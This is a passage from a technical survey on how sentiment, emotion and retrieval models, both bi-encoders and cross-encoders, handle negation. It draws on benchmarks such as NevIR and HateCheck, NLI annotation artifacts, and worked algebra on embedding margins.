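|---|---|---|---|---|
| This book is not … | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| I don't think this book is … | 46.9 | 99.4 | 70.5 | 100.0 |
| I can't find anything … to say about this book | 6.0 | 88.7 | 91.5 | 99.2 |

Both models handled the plain "not". On the third template, DistilBERT output "negative" for nearly every sentence, whichever adjective it contained, so its average accuracy was close to chance, at 47%. This is the negation shortcut, but it is limited to certain phrasings, since the same model had no trouble with "not awful".

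Double negation was harder. DistilBERT was never right on "It isn't true that this book isn't nice", and it was right 35% of the time when "awful" replaced "nice". Scores this far below half suggest that the model often processed only one of the two negations, classifying "isn't nice" as negative and "isn't awful" as positive. RoBERTa scored 77% with "nice" and 98% with "awful". Both models usually failed on reversals without a negation cue, such as "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong.", where DistilBERT was right 3% of the time and RoBERTa 10%.

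### Edited film reviews

Instead of using templates, which make artificial sentences, researchers can edit real texts so that the label flips. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) describes the best-known dataset of this kind, in which crowd workers made the smallest changes that reversed the sentiment of IMDb film reviews while keeping them coherent. According to *PairCFR* (2024), the dataset has 2,440 original reviews, each paired with one revision, and 488 of these pairs are for testing. Experts made a second set of edits, called a contrast set, which also has 488 originals and 488 revisions. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) cites an average accuracy loss of around 6.8% when classifiers move from original texts to human-made contrast sets.

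That figure measures the effect of all kinds of edits, not just negation. An editor can reverse a review by replacing "brilliant" with "dull", changing a star rating or adding "not", and a classifier that ignored "not" would still correctly label most reviews reversed by replacing adjectives. The IMDb reviews Aarab used average 293 tokens, so reversing one usually takes several changes. Isolating the effect of negation would require sorting the edits by type and scoring each type separately.

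*Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) objects to edited reviews altogether. It argues that for tasks such as sentiment analysis, where many real datasets exist, a test on another real domain is generally more informative. This is sound advice for estimating overall accuracy but not for testing negation, because another ordinary dataset would probably hide the failure as SST-2 does.

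### Zero-shot tests on hate speech

In hate speech detection, a zero-shot classifier has been tested directly on both hateful and harmless negated text. *HateCheck* (2020) is a set of 29 tests in which each harmless text is a minimal edit of a hateful one. Two of the tests concern negation. According to *Checking HateCheck* (2022), one has 140 hateful texts in which a positive statement is negated, as in the claim that some group's lives "do not matter", and the other has 133 harmless texts in which a hateful statement is negated, as in the claim that no member of the group "deserves to die".

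Goldzycher and Schneider (2022), in *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection*, tested an NLI cross-encoder on HateCheck with the hypothesis "That contains hate speech." It classified 79.4% of all texts correctly, including 100% of the hateful negations but only 33.1% of the harmless ones. The perfect score is not good evidence that the model used the negation, because the model tended to label texts hateful, including every text that quoted hate speech in order to condemn it. Other wordings of the hypothesis lowered overall accuracy to as little as 66.6%.

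Language models make the same mistake less often. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3 mislabelled 37.0% of the harmless negations and Flan-T5 22.0%, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. Both models are much less capable than current ones, and hate speech differs from sentiment because hostile words are strong evidence for one label. Still, the scores show that neither a cross-encoder, which reads text and label together, nor a language model is guaranteed to handle negation correctly.

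### Whether a few labelled examples help

There appear to be few, if any, published tests of SetFit, a trained head on frozen embeddings, or a cosine zero-shot classifier on sentiment or emotion texts that contain a negation. The main evaluations of these methods report only overall scores, without separating the texts that contain a negation. For example, Tunstall and colleagues report that SetFit's accuracy rose from 88.5% with 8 examples per class to 90.4% with 64 on customer reviews, and from 48.8% to 76.2% on a dataset of emotions in tweets.

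Aarab's zero-shot comparison from 2026 has the same limit. Its larger general-purpose encoders reached macro-F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.89 on sentiment and 0.36 to 0.51 on emotion, while the older encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 reached 0.35 on sentiment. A classifier that gives every text the same label scores about 0.33 with two equally common labels. A negation test would mean little for an encoder this weak, because it cannot tell "happy" from "sad" reviews by their similarity to the label sentences.

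How these classifiers handle "I am not happy" must therefore be inferred mostly from similarity tests such as HEROS and SemAntoNeg, and from the binary intent task, which is the closest direct evidence. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* also provides an indirect sign that negation lowers their accuracy. It found that training an encoder on negation raised its scores on the sentiment datasets in MTEB, where a trained head classifies the text.

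In the intent tests, Zhang and colleagues represented each intent by a prototype, the average of the vectors of its name and any labelled examples, and assigned each text to the intent with the closest prototype. With SetFit's encoder, ten examples per intent raised accuracy on ordinary requests from 61.1% to 83.3%, but on implicatures only from 22.2% to 28.2%. Examples mainly helped with texts worded like the examples. Part of the gap is due to implicatures that fit several intents, since GPT-4 was right on only 55.2% of them when choosing from a short list that included the correct intent. Negated texts may behave differently, but these results give no reason to expect affirmative examples to help a classifier handle "not".

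If the examples do contain negations, a little algebra shows what a prototype classifier gains. Suppose "not" adds the same δ to every review, and let P₀ and N₀ be the positive and negative prototypes with every "not" taken out of the examples. If a share r of the positive examples and a share q of the negative ones contain "not", the prototypes are P₀ + rδ and N₀ + qδ. Treating the score as a plain dot product, adding "not" to a new review changes it by

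δ · (P₀ − N₀) − (q − r) ‖δ‖²

The second term measures the effect of negations in the examples. If four of ten negative examples contain "not" and one of ten positive examples does, then q − r = 0.3. At a similarity of 0.95 between a sentence and its negation, ‖δ‖² is 0.10, so the examples lower the score by an extra 0.03, about a fifth of the 0.14 margin in the earlier worked example. They also lower the score of "not bad" by 0.03, which makes that error worse. A trained head can give δ much more weight than an average does, but it has the same difficulty with "not bad" as long as δ is constant.

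Embeddings contain at least some of the information that a classifier head needs to handle negation. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) detected negation from BERT embeddings with 99.25% accuracy, and 11 dimensions were enough for 95% of that accuracy. But detecting a cue is easier than combining it with the word it negates, and a small set of examples may not include the combination. If negation decides the label in 11% of texts, as in SST-2, the chance that sixteen random examples include no such text is 0.89¹⁶, or about 16%. If rarer texts like "not bad" make up 3% of the data, sixteen random examples contain none of them 61% of the time, and 128 examples contain none 2% of the time.

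A few chosen examples are therefore likely to help more than a few random ones, provided they include both "not happy" and "not bad". With SetFit, they could change the encoder as well as the head. In the earlier case of 16 reviews and 80 pairs, each review appears in ten pairs on average, so training could adjust the embedding of a single "not bad" review about ten times. It is unclear whether that is enough to change how the encoder treats other negated sentences, but a small experiment could settle it.

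### Designing a sound test

A classification test with negated inputs starts with affirmative texts that the classifier labels correctly. If it mislabels "I am happy with this phone", its label for "I am not happy with this phone" doesn't show whether it handles negation correctly. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) applies this rule to language models, counting how often an answer changes under negation only among questions that the model first answered correctly. Recent models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of these cases.

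Each text then needs several edited versions, and the set must include both positive and negative originals:

| Version | Positive original | Negative original | Should the label flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The screen is good | The screen is bad | – |
| Negation | The screen is not good | The screen is not bad | yes |
| Control edit of equal length | The screen is very good | The screen is very bad | no |
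| Irrelevant negation | The screen is good, no doubt about it | The screen is bad, no doubt about it | no |

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the predicted label changes. The control edit shows how often inserting any word changes the label. If a classifier flips on 60% of the negated texts and on 25% of the control edits, a large part of its response to negation is general instability. The last row covers what *Sentiment analysis is not solved!* (2019) calls irrelevant negation, where the sentiment word lies outside the scope of the negation cue.

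Separate results for each version are needed to identify the error. The next table gives the scores of four idealised classifiers, in percent.

| Classifier | "Not good" correct | "Not bad" correct | Flips on control edits | Flips on positive texts with irrelevant negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handles negation correctly | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the cue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treats any cue as negative | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
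| Labels every edited text at random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The last two classifiers both average 50% on negated texts, and so have the same accuracy drop, for entirely different reasons.

It also helps to record the scores behind the labels and how far negation moves them, as Zhou and colleagues did for language models. For a cosine classifier, this movement is the change in x · (p − n). If the scores move in the right direction but too little, better label sentences or a trained head might be enough. If they move in the wrong direction, the encoder needs to change.

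Automatic editing needs checking, as the carry-on question showed. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) checks its generated texts automatically. For harmless texts that negate a hateful statement, it deletes the negation and uses an NLI model to test whether the remaining text is hateful. Tests also need to score each form of negation separately. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) replaced affixes such as "un-" with "not" in sentiment sentences and concluded that affixes were the stronger cue for language models.

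Emotion labels need a different scoring rule because a negated text often has no single opposite label. A classifier that labels "I am not happy" as "joy" is clearly wrong, but human annotators have to decide whether "sadness", "anger" or "neutral" is right.

With 100 test pairs, a measured rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten points either way, and hundreds of sentences from a single template provide much less information than the same number of independent ones. Few-shot results also vary with the training examples. Tunstall and colleagues averaged over ten random draws, and with 8 examples per class the standard deviation on the emotion dataset was 4.5 points. To find out whether negated examples help, an experimenter would train each classifier twice on every draw, once on the original examples and once with a few replaced by negated texts of the same label, and compare the two on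 the same test pairs.

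## Bi-encoders and cross-encoders compared

A bi-encoder compresses a review into one vector without seeing the label, whereas a cross-encoder processes the two together. This plausibly helps cross-encoders with negation, and most comparisons have found that they handle it better. But many cross-encoders also fail on negation, so the usual summary that only cross-encoders handle it is too strong. Part of the gap also comes from differences in training data.

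### How a cross-encoder can use "not"

Both designs are transformers. At each layer, attention updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens in the input, using weights that the model computes from the vectors. When a cross-encoder tests "I am not happy with this phone" against "This text is positive", the vector for "positive" can therefore include information from "not" and "happy" at every layer.

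A bi-encoder encodes the review and the label separately, so "not" in a review and "positive" in a label never appear in the same input. Attention can still combine "not" with "happy" inside the review, so the encoder could give "I am not happy with this phone" a vector close to that of "I am unhappy with this phone". However, it has to do so without access to the labels. To score the review "The screen is great but the battery isn't" correctly against both "The customer likes the screen" and "The customer likes the battery", the vector must record which part the negation applies to, along with anything else a label might mention. A cross-encoder can pick out the relevant part of the review because it reads the label too. The difference is smaller when the only labels are "positive" and "negative", since the vector needs just one direction for sentiment.

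A cross-encoder can learn to use "not", but whether it does depends on its training examples. If subject matter alone is enough to classify nearly all of them correctly, training will do little to make the model use "not".

### The NevIR benchmark

The best-known comparison of bi-encoders and cross-encoders comes from search. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2024) contains 2,556 pairs of passages that differ mainly in a negation. The pairs come from passages that contain a negation and versions that people had edited to undo the negation or change its scope. For each passage in a pair, crowd workers wrote a question that only that passage answers.

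In one pair, both passages describe how stainless steel replaced nickel in coins, but one makes an exception for the United States and Canada and the other includes them. One question asks which countries did not replace nickel, and the other asks which did. A search model has to rank the right passage first for each question. The passages average about 115 words and typically differ in five to ten of them, and most of the paired questions differ in two to five words. Workers writing the questions could not use a word that appeared in only one of the passages, so counting shared words doesn't help. TF-IDF, a classic word-matching method, got only 2.0% of the pairs right.

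A pair counts as correct only if the model ranks the right passage first for both questions. Random guessing has a one-half chance on each question, so it gets 25% of the pairs right. A model that ignores negation ranks the same passage first for both questions, so it always gets exactly one of the two right. Its accuracy on individual questions is 50%, but it gets 0% of the pairs right, which is worse than guessing.

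The algebra for a bi-encoder resembles the earlier margin calculation. Let d₁ and d₂ be the vectors of the passages and D = d₁ − d₂. Write the two question vectors as q + ε and q − ε, where q is their average and ε is half their difference. The question that belongs to d₁ needs (q + ε) · D > 0, and the question that belongs to d₂ needs (q − ε) · D < 0. Both hold only if

ε · D > |q · D|

The right side measures how much better one passage fits the questions' shared subject for any reason, such as slightly different wording. The left side is the effect of the negation. It is the product of two differences, one between the questions and one between the passages. Both are small when an encoder gives each sentence and its negation similar vectors, so such an encoder will usually fail.

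| Design | Models | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoders | 9 | 6.8% to 11.1% |
| Late interaction | 2 | 13.0% and 19.7% |
| Guessing | – | 25% |
| Cross-encoders | 9 | 22.4% to 50.6% |

Late interaction is an intermediate design, used by a model called ColBERT. It encodes question and passage separately but keeps one vector per token, and computes

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

so each question token qᵢ counts only its best match among the passage tokens dⱼ. This avoids pooling, and the "not" in a passage keeps its own vector. But that vector enters the score only if it is the best match for some question token. Weller and colleagues inspected a sample of ColBERT's comparisons and found no case in which it was. Keeping a vector for "not" is therefore little use if the scoring rule skips it.

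The type of error also depends on the architecture. When cross-encoders and NLI models got a pair wrong, they mostly ranked the passage with the negation first for both questions, a possible sign of the negation shortcut. Bi-encoders ranked the negated and the edited passage first about equally often, and they reversed both rankings more often than other models did. The vectors of one bi-encoder, RocketQA, did respond to the negation, but the model reversed about 20% of pairs, well above the share it got right.

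### What a score near 25% means

Weller and colleagues compare each model with random ranking, and some newer bi-encoders score close to it. *NSFL* (2026) measured 25.6% for BGE-Large-v1.5 and 19.1% for E5-base-v2. The same table gives the share of single questions that each model got right, 61.1% and 57.7%, and together the two figures show what kind of errors occurred. Let a be the share of single questions right, b the share of pairs with both right and w the share with both wrong. All other pairs have one right, so

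a = b + (1 − b − w) / 2, which gives w = 1 + b − 2a

The next table applies this formula. It also includes a cross-encoder, bge-reranker-v2-m3. Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this model on NevIR in *Preference Is Not Position*, and it got 70.0% of single questions and 43.4% of pairs right.

| Model | Both right | Both wrong | Same passage first for both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores negation | 0% | 0% | 100% |
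| Guesses | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| E5-base-v2 (bi-encoder) | 19.1% | 3.8% | 77.1% |
| BGE-Large-v1.5 (bi-encoder) | 25.6% | 3.3% | 71.1% |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 (cross-encoder) | 43.4% | 3.5% | 53.1% |

BGE-Large-v1.5 scores about the same as guessing would, but it behaves differently. When its ranking changes between the two questions, the change is right almost nine times out of ten, though the ranking usually doesn't change. In the terms of the algebra, ε · D has the right sign but is too small. The cross-encoder makes this error less often, and still ranks the same passage first for both questions in more than half of the pairs. On this evidence, cross-encoders respond to negation more often than bi-encoders, but neither design does so reliably.

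### Separating design from size and training data

The nine bi-encoders and nine cross-encoders also differ in size and training data, so their ranges don't isolate the effect of the design. That takes pairs of models that are otherwise alike. Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) supply some of these pairs in *Reproducing NevIR*, where they reran most of the original models, with nearly identical results, and added newer ones. The next table combines scores from both papers. MS MARCO is a large collection of real search queries with matching passages.

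| What changes | What stays the same | Models | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | MS MARCO, 85 million parameters | RocketQA v2, bi-encoder to cross-encoder | 7.8% to 22.4% |
| Design (and size) | MS MARCO | RocketQA v1, bi-encoder to cross-encoder | 9.1% to 26.3% |
| Design | MS MARCO, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters | RepLlama (bi-encoder) to RankLlama (cross-encoder) | 13.0% to 31.6% |
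| Size | MS MARCO, cross-encoder | MonoT5, 61 million to 2.85 billion parameters | 27.7% to 50.6% |
| Training | Bi-encoder, Mistral with 7 billion parameters | Promptriever to GritLM | 19.7% to 39.0% |
| Training | Cross-encoder, 270 to 278 million parameters | bge-reranker-base to jina-reranker-v2 | 32.2% to 65.2% |

Cross-encoders score 15 to 19 points higher than bi-encoders trained on roughly the same data. The gain is similar across the three pairs, so the difference in design probably has a real effect. The RocketQA v2 pair is the cleanest of the original comparisons because both versions have 85 million parameters, while the v1 cross-encoder is nearly twice the size of its bi-encoder. However, van den Elsen and colleagues could not rerun either RocketQA pair because of software problems, so those figures rest on one measurement.

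Training affects scores at least as much as architecture does. GritLM and Promptriever are both bi-encoders built on Mistral, but GritLM scores twice as high. Its developers trained it to generate text as well as embeddings, which van den Elsen and colleagues suggest may help with negation, though they did not test this. GritLM also beats RankLlama, a cross-encoder with as many parameters. The encoders compared in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* score from 8.1% to 40.6% on NevIR, which also suggests that training can greatly change a bi-encoder's score.

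The largest gap in the table is between two cross-encoders of almost equal size. Van den Elsen and colleagues suspect that jina-reranker-v2 had more or better training data on negation. Its developers have not published that data, so outsiders cannot check. The data may include NevIR itself, which has been public since 2023.

Model size helps less consistently. MonoT5 improves with each increase in size, but RankLlama, with more than twice as many parameters as the largest MonoT5, scores 19 points lower. Among bi-encoders, gte-Qwen2 scores 11.8% with 1.5 billion parameters and 19.0% with 7 billion, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scores 22.6%.

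Reading everything together does not guarantee a good result either. Van den Elsen and colleagues asked language models to rank both passages in one prompt, so the models could compare them directly. Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters got 11.4%, slightly less than the bi-encoder built on a model of the same family and size. With 7 billion parameters it got 36.9%, against 19.0% for the bi-encoder. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, at 77.3%, but it is now an old model, and newer ones may score higher.

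NevIR's nine original bi-encoders had learned mainly from search queries or from questions and answers, rather than from NLI data. In HEROS, encoders with this kind of training gave a sentence and its negation especially similar vectors. The range of 6.8% to 11.1% therefore describes bi-encoders made for search, and a bi-encoder trained on contradictions might perform differently.

Weller and colleagues point out that the cross-encoders trained on NLI datasets generally did better than those trained on MS MARCO, and attribute this to the shortage of negation in MS MARCO. Their scores support this only weakly, because the middle-sized MonoT5, trained on MS MARCO, scored 34.9%, higher than both NLI models (30.2% and 34.1%).

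### The exceptions in the negation taxonomy

A bi-encoder trained on NLI data does appear in the study by Petcu and colleagues, who compared 20 models on each type of negation in their taxonomy. They used GPT-4o-mini to write about 1,500 pairs of questions and passages in the style of NevIR, scored in the same way. Most bi-encoders did badly on every type of negation, and most cross-encoders did well. Each group had one clear exception:

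- Sentence-T5, a bi-encoder with 220 million parameters, did well. It was also the best bi-encoder on NevIR itself.
- nli-deberta-v3-base, a cross-encoder with 184 million parameters, did badly.

Both exceptions were trained on NLI data, so NLI training cannot always help or always hurt a model's handling of negation. It probably helped Sentence-T5, as it seems to have done in HEROS.

nli-deberta-v3-base probably failed because the task didn't match its training. It was trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, but here it had to score a question against a passage, and a passage does not entail a question. A cross-encoder trained on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a text answers a question, did well on the same test. If this explanation is right, the result is weak evidence about how well nli-deberta-v3-base works as a zero-shot classifier. There it would judge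 whether a text entails a statement such as "This text is positive", which is the task it was trained on.

Petcu and colleagues also found that the differences were statistically significant, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹ when models were grouped by design and about 0.0002 when they were grouped by training objective. These tests cannot separate the two effects because the groupings largely coincide. Every model trained for ranking was a cross-encoder, and no model trained for retrieval was. Sentence similarity was the only objective used for both bi-encoders and cross-encoders, with one model of each.

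The scores on the generated data also call for some caution. Human annotators got only about 66% of the pairs right, so many questions probably have no clear answer. The generated passages average about 35 words, less than a third as long as those in NevIR, where all the models did worse. This would be expected for bi-encoders, because pooling gives one negation less influence on the vector of a longer text. But cross-encoders also did worse on NevIR, so length can't be the only reason.

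The type of negation also matters. On both datasets, models did better with "no", "not" and "none" than with affixes or implicit negations such as "refuse". An automatic classifier sorted the 225 validation pairs in NevIR into 79 with words like "not", 54 with affixes, 44 with implicit negation, 17 with other types and 31 in which it found no negation. A model's NevIR score is therefore an average over different problems, and may understate how well the model would do as a classifier that mostly receives phrases like "not happy".

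### Negation in current search models

Bian and colleagues tested two rerankers in a more realistic setting, where a search system first collects candidate passages and a reranker then reorders the top 20. The first stage, which combined scores from an embedding model, a second type of encoder and word matching, got 10.8% of the NevIR pairs right. Reranking raised this to 43.4% with bge-reranker-v2-m3 and to 59.0% with Qwen3-14B, a language model that graded each passage from 0 to 4. These figures are not strictly comparable with published NevIR scores, because the rerankers also had to order other passages and the first-stage scores could break ties.

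In 571 of 2,736 cases (21%), Qwen3-14B gave both the right passage and its near-opposite a grade of 4, which meant that the passage explicitly met every condition in the question. So this model, too, often missed the negation, although it read question and passage together. Another 167 cases were ties at lower grades. When the two grades differed, the right passage got the higher one 92% of the time.

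Bian and colleagues also had a person review 76 of the questions. The reviewer saw no difference between the passages for 19 questions and left four unresolved. Of the 52 remaining answers that could be compared, five contradicted the official one. Weller and colleagues had found NevIR trivial for people, but they tested only three annotators, who each ranked ten pairs. If the review is typical, a perfect score is unattainable, and the best models are closer to human level than they appear from the figures.

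In *Coverage Under Contradiction* (November 2026), Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues present a benchmark that tests embedding models without a reranker. They took documents that support a known claim and used a language model to rewrite the relevant passage to support the opposite. For example, one document says that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" after an infection, and the edited version says that it often remains elevated. They made 63,372 such pairs and measured how often each search method scored the original above the edited version.

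| Method | All pairs | Pairs with the smallest edits |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 68.8% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 56.0% | 58.1% |
| Jina v5 (small) | 52.2% | 56.3% |

The smallest edits changed less than 2% of the text. Typical score differences for the two embedding models were about 0.01 or less. Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that word matching separates the documents much better than the embedding models, which perform near chance.

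The result shows that even a strong current encoder gives a document nearly the same score when one of its claims is reversed. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the search queries were broad topics, and a document that says the count stays high is as relevant to them as one that says it returns to normal. BM25 does not model negation, so its preference for the originals must come from differences in wording, such as a lost match with a query word. The reversed claim was also only a small part of each document. The study did not test a cross-encoder, so it can't be used to compare the two designs. For classifying short reviews, it adds to the evidence that making bi-encoders larger and newer has not by itself removed their insensitivity to negation.

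### Scores on ordinary classification

Aarab's zero-shot benchmark includes both bi-encoders and cross-encoders. If classification depended heavily on handling negation well, cross-encoders should have a clear lead. The next table gives macro-F1 for some of the 38 models. Of the 22 datasets, six concern sentiment and two concern emotion. Five of the sentiment datasets contain reviews labelled positive or negative, and the sixth, Financial PhraseBank, contains financial news and has a neutral class as well. The column for the review datasets is an average calculated from Aarab's scores on those five.

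| Model | Design | Sentiment | Five review datasets | Financial news | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Cross-encoder | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| deberta-v3-large-nli | Cross-encoder (NLI) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Bi-encoder | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| gte-modernbert-base | Bi-encoder | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| gte-large-en-v1.5 | Bi-encoder | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
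| gte-reranker-modernbert-base | Cross-encoder | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| ms-marco-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Cross-encoder | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Bi-encoder | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The best bi-encoders and cross-encoders have similar scores. On sentiment, the best NLI cross-encoder leads the bi-encoder gte-large-en-v1.5 by 0.05. The two are level on the five review datasets, so the whole difference comes from the financial news, where gte-large-en-v1.5 scores 0.49. The neutral class is a likely reason, since a factual sentence about a company may not resemble a description of neutral sentiment. On emotion, a bi-encoder scores highest.

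Some of these models come in matched pairs. The two ModernBERT models share a 149-million-parameter network, and the bi-encoder scores higher on sentiment (0.87 against 0.82) and the same on emotion. The Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters score almost the same, with 0.81 for the bi-encoder and 0.80 for the cross-encoder. With 8 billion parameters, the cross-encoder is better on sentiment and slightly worse on emotion. Only the MiniLM pair shows a large advantage for the cross-encoder, and both of those models are weak. None of these comparisons is fully controlled, because developers train embedding models and rerankers on different data.

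Cross-encoders' advantage of about 15 to 19 points in NevIR therefore shrinks to almost nothing in ordinary classification. Good bi-encoders may handle the negations in reviews well enough, since a vector needs to capture much less detail to match the labels "positive" and "negative" than to match a detailed question. Or they may handle negations badly, with little effect on average scores because negation seldom decides the label.

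A calculation with the film-review snippets from Rotten Tomatoes shows how little the averages can settle. If negation decides the label as often as in SST-2, the earlier calculation applies here too, and a classifier that ignores every cue and is otherwise right with probability a has an overall accuracy of

0.89 · a + 0.11 · (1 − a) = 0.11 + 0.78 · a

A classifier that ignored all negation would have an accuracy of at most 0.89 on this dataset. Qwen3-Reranker-8B scores 0.90, so if macro-F1 is close to accuracy here, it must get some of the deciding negations right. gte-large-en-v1.5 scores 0.87 and probably handles some negations too, because a classifier that ignored them would have to be right 97% of the time otherwise, which is implausibly high. The 0.82 scored by gte-modernbert-base is equally compatible with a classifier that ignores all negation and is right 91% of the time otherwise,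 and with one that handles negation perfectly and makes 18% errors for other reasons.

Emotion scores are even less informative about negation. A macro-F1 of 0.5 means that roughly half of the labels are wrong. If a quarter of the texts contain a negation, as in ordinary English, mislabelling all of them would account for only about half of the errors.

Aarab also checked whether skill at NLI predicts success at zero-shot classification, measuring NLI skill by how reliably a model scores entailed pairs above neutral or contradictory ones. For NLI cross-encoders, the relationship was almost linear. The embedding models had very similar NLI scores but widely different classification scores, so an encoder's ability to separate entailment from contradiction is a weak predictor of how well it classifies. The same could be true of negation tests, which is another reason not to infer a classifier's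 error rate directly from NevIR results.

### A comparison with shared base models

The question of whether design or training matters has also come up in psychology. Kainz, Labek and Viviani (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Encoders for Semantic Similarity Assessment in Psychological Questionnaires*, asked whether similar wording explains why people answer two questionnaire items alike. They used 502 German-speaking participants' answers to two personality questionnaires. For each of three base models, they compared a bi-encoder with a cross-encoder built on the same network. The table gives R², which is how much of the variation in the strength of correlation between answers is explained by the model's similarity scores.

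| Base model | Items | Bi-encoder | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | English | 0.490 | 0.009 |
| MiniLM-L6 | German | 0.277 | 0.004 |
| ModernBERT | English | 0.414 | 0.276 |
| ModernBERT | German | 0.028 | 0.270 |
| RoBERTa | English | 0.123 | 0.285 |
| RoBERTa | German | 0.290 | 0.277 |

The bi-encoder is clearly better in three of the six comparisons, the cross-encoder is clearly better in two, and the last is about even. Kainz and colleagues conclude that the results depend more on how a model was trained than on its design, though they note that they had only a few matched pairs. The two models in each pair share a network but were trained on different data. The MiniLM cross-encoder, for instance, was trained to rank search results, which may be why it failed to measure similarity between questionnaire items.

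The study holds the network constant better than most, but it cannot show which design handles negation, because Kainz and colleagues discarded the sign of each correlation. "I am often happy" and "I am not often happy" would have a strong negative correlation, which counts the same as a strong positive one, so a model that ignored the "not" and rated the items as nearly identical would do well. Kainz and colleagues also suggest that cross-encoders gain most when matching a short text with a long one, whereas questionnaire items are all short. Matching a review with a label sentence falls somewhere in between.

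None of these studies tests both designs as classifiers on the same negated texts. The closest comparison is between two separate tests from the previous section. In one, SetFit's main encoder, a bi-encoder, labelled most refusals correctly. In the other, an NLI cross-encoder mislabelled two thirds of the harmless texts that negate a hateful statement. These results don't follow the pattern of NevIR, but the tasks are too different to show which design handles negation better.

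## When a classifier overreacts to negation words

A classifier that uses the negation shortcut treats any "not" as evidence for one label. This shortcut matters most for zero-shot classifiers built on NLI data, because the people who wrote that data used "not" much more often for one label than for the others.

### How "not" became a sign of contradiction

Much of the training data for NLI models comes from two datasets, SNLI and MNLI. SNLI has about 570,000 sentence pairs with picture captions as premises, and MNLI has about 430,000 pairs from ten genres. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in both, and often the quickest way to write a false one was to negate the premise. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

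In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The label depends on how the premise and hypothesis relate, so a classifier without the premise should do no better than guessing. It reached 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on one of MNLI's two test sets, where always giving the most common label scores about 35%. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were among the strongest signs of contradiction. An NLI model of the time that used both sentences scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs that this classifier got right and only 72.7% on the rest.

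Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) measured the bias in SNLI in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*. Among pairs that contain "no", "not" or "n't", 58.4% are contradictions and 20.0% are entailments, while each label makes up a third of the whole dataset. Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals...*, found that every SNLI pair with "nobody is" is a contradiction.

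The bias comes from how people wrote the data. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) converted questions and answers into NLI pairs automatically, and negation words were no longer among the strongest signs of non-entailment. *IndoNLI* (2021) is an Indonesian dataset written partly by lay people and partly by experts. The three words most typical of contradiction were all negations in the lay people's part, but only one of the top three was a negation in the experts' part.

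Sentence encoders can learn the shortcut too. Dasgupta and colleagues tested InferSent, an encoder trained on SNLI, on pairs of comparison sentences. "The woman is more cheerful than the man" contradicts "The woman is not more cheerful than the man" but entails "The man is not more cheerful than the woman". InferSent labelled most of both kinds as contradictions and got 45.2% right, less than if it had always answered "contradiction". After they retrained it from scratch on SNLI plus 40,000 comparison pairs, it got over 99% of new comparisons right, and its SNLI accuracy stayed at about 85%. The training data had therefore caused the error, although the new test pairs followed the same templates as the added training pairs.

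### What the shortcut does to a zero-shot classifier

The crowd workers' negations were in the hypotheses, so the bias affects a zero-shot classifier most directly when the label sentence itself contains a negation, as in "This text is neither positive nor negative". A model with the shortcut would tend to predict contradiction for that label whatever the text said. This may partly explain why the software-engineering classifiers discussed earlier seemed almost never to choose a neutral class with a long negated description. An encoder that ignored the negation would produce the same result, so those scores don't distinguish the two errors.

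A negation in the text matters only if the model has learned a broader rule, such as "one sentence has a negation and the other doesn't, so they contradict each other". Take the review "There is nothing I don't love here", which is praise, and the raw scores from the earlier example. A model that understands the review might give "This text is positive" 3 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −2 for contradiction, and give "This text is negative" the reverse. Suppose the shortcut adds 6 to the contradiction score whenever the text has a cue and the label sentence has none. Then

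s(positive) = 3 − log(e^0 + e^4) ≈ −1.0

s(negative) = −2 − log(e^0 + e^9) ≈ −11.0

The probability of "positive" falls from about 95% to 27%, but "negative" falls even further, so a classifier that picks the highest score still gives the right label. The shortcut does harm when a system judges each label separately. If the system accepts only labels above 50%, it will reject both and file the review under "none of these". The same problem affects emotion classifiers that allow several labels per text, and any system that tests a single hypothesis.

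A different error would produce the wrong label even when the classifier picks the label with the highest score. If the model connects "don't" with "love" but misses "nothing", it treats the review as "I don't love it here", and the two labels swap scores. Some of the fine-tuned sentiment models in the template tests made this kind of mistake with double negations. To avoid it, a model has to reverse the sentiment twice so that the reversals cancel. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) looks for causal evidence of such composition in NLI.

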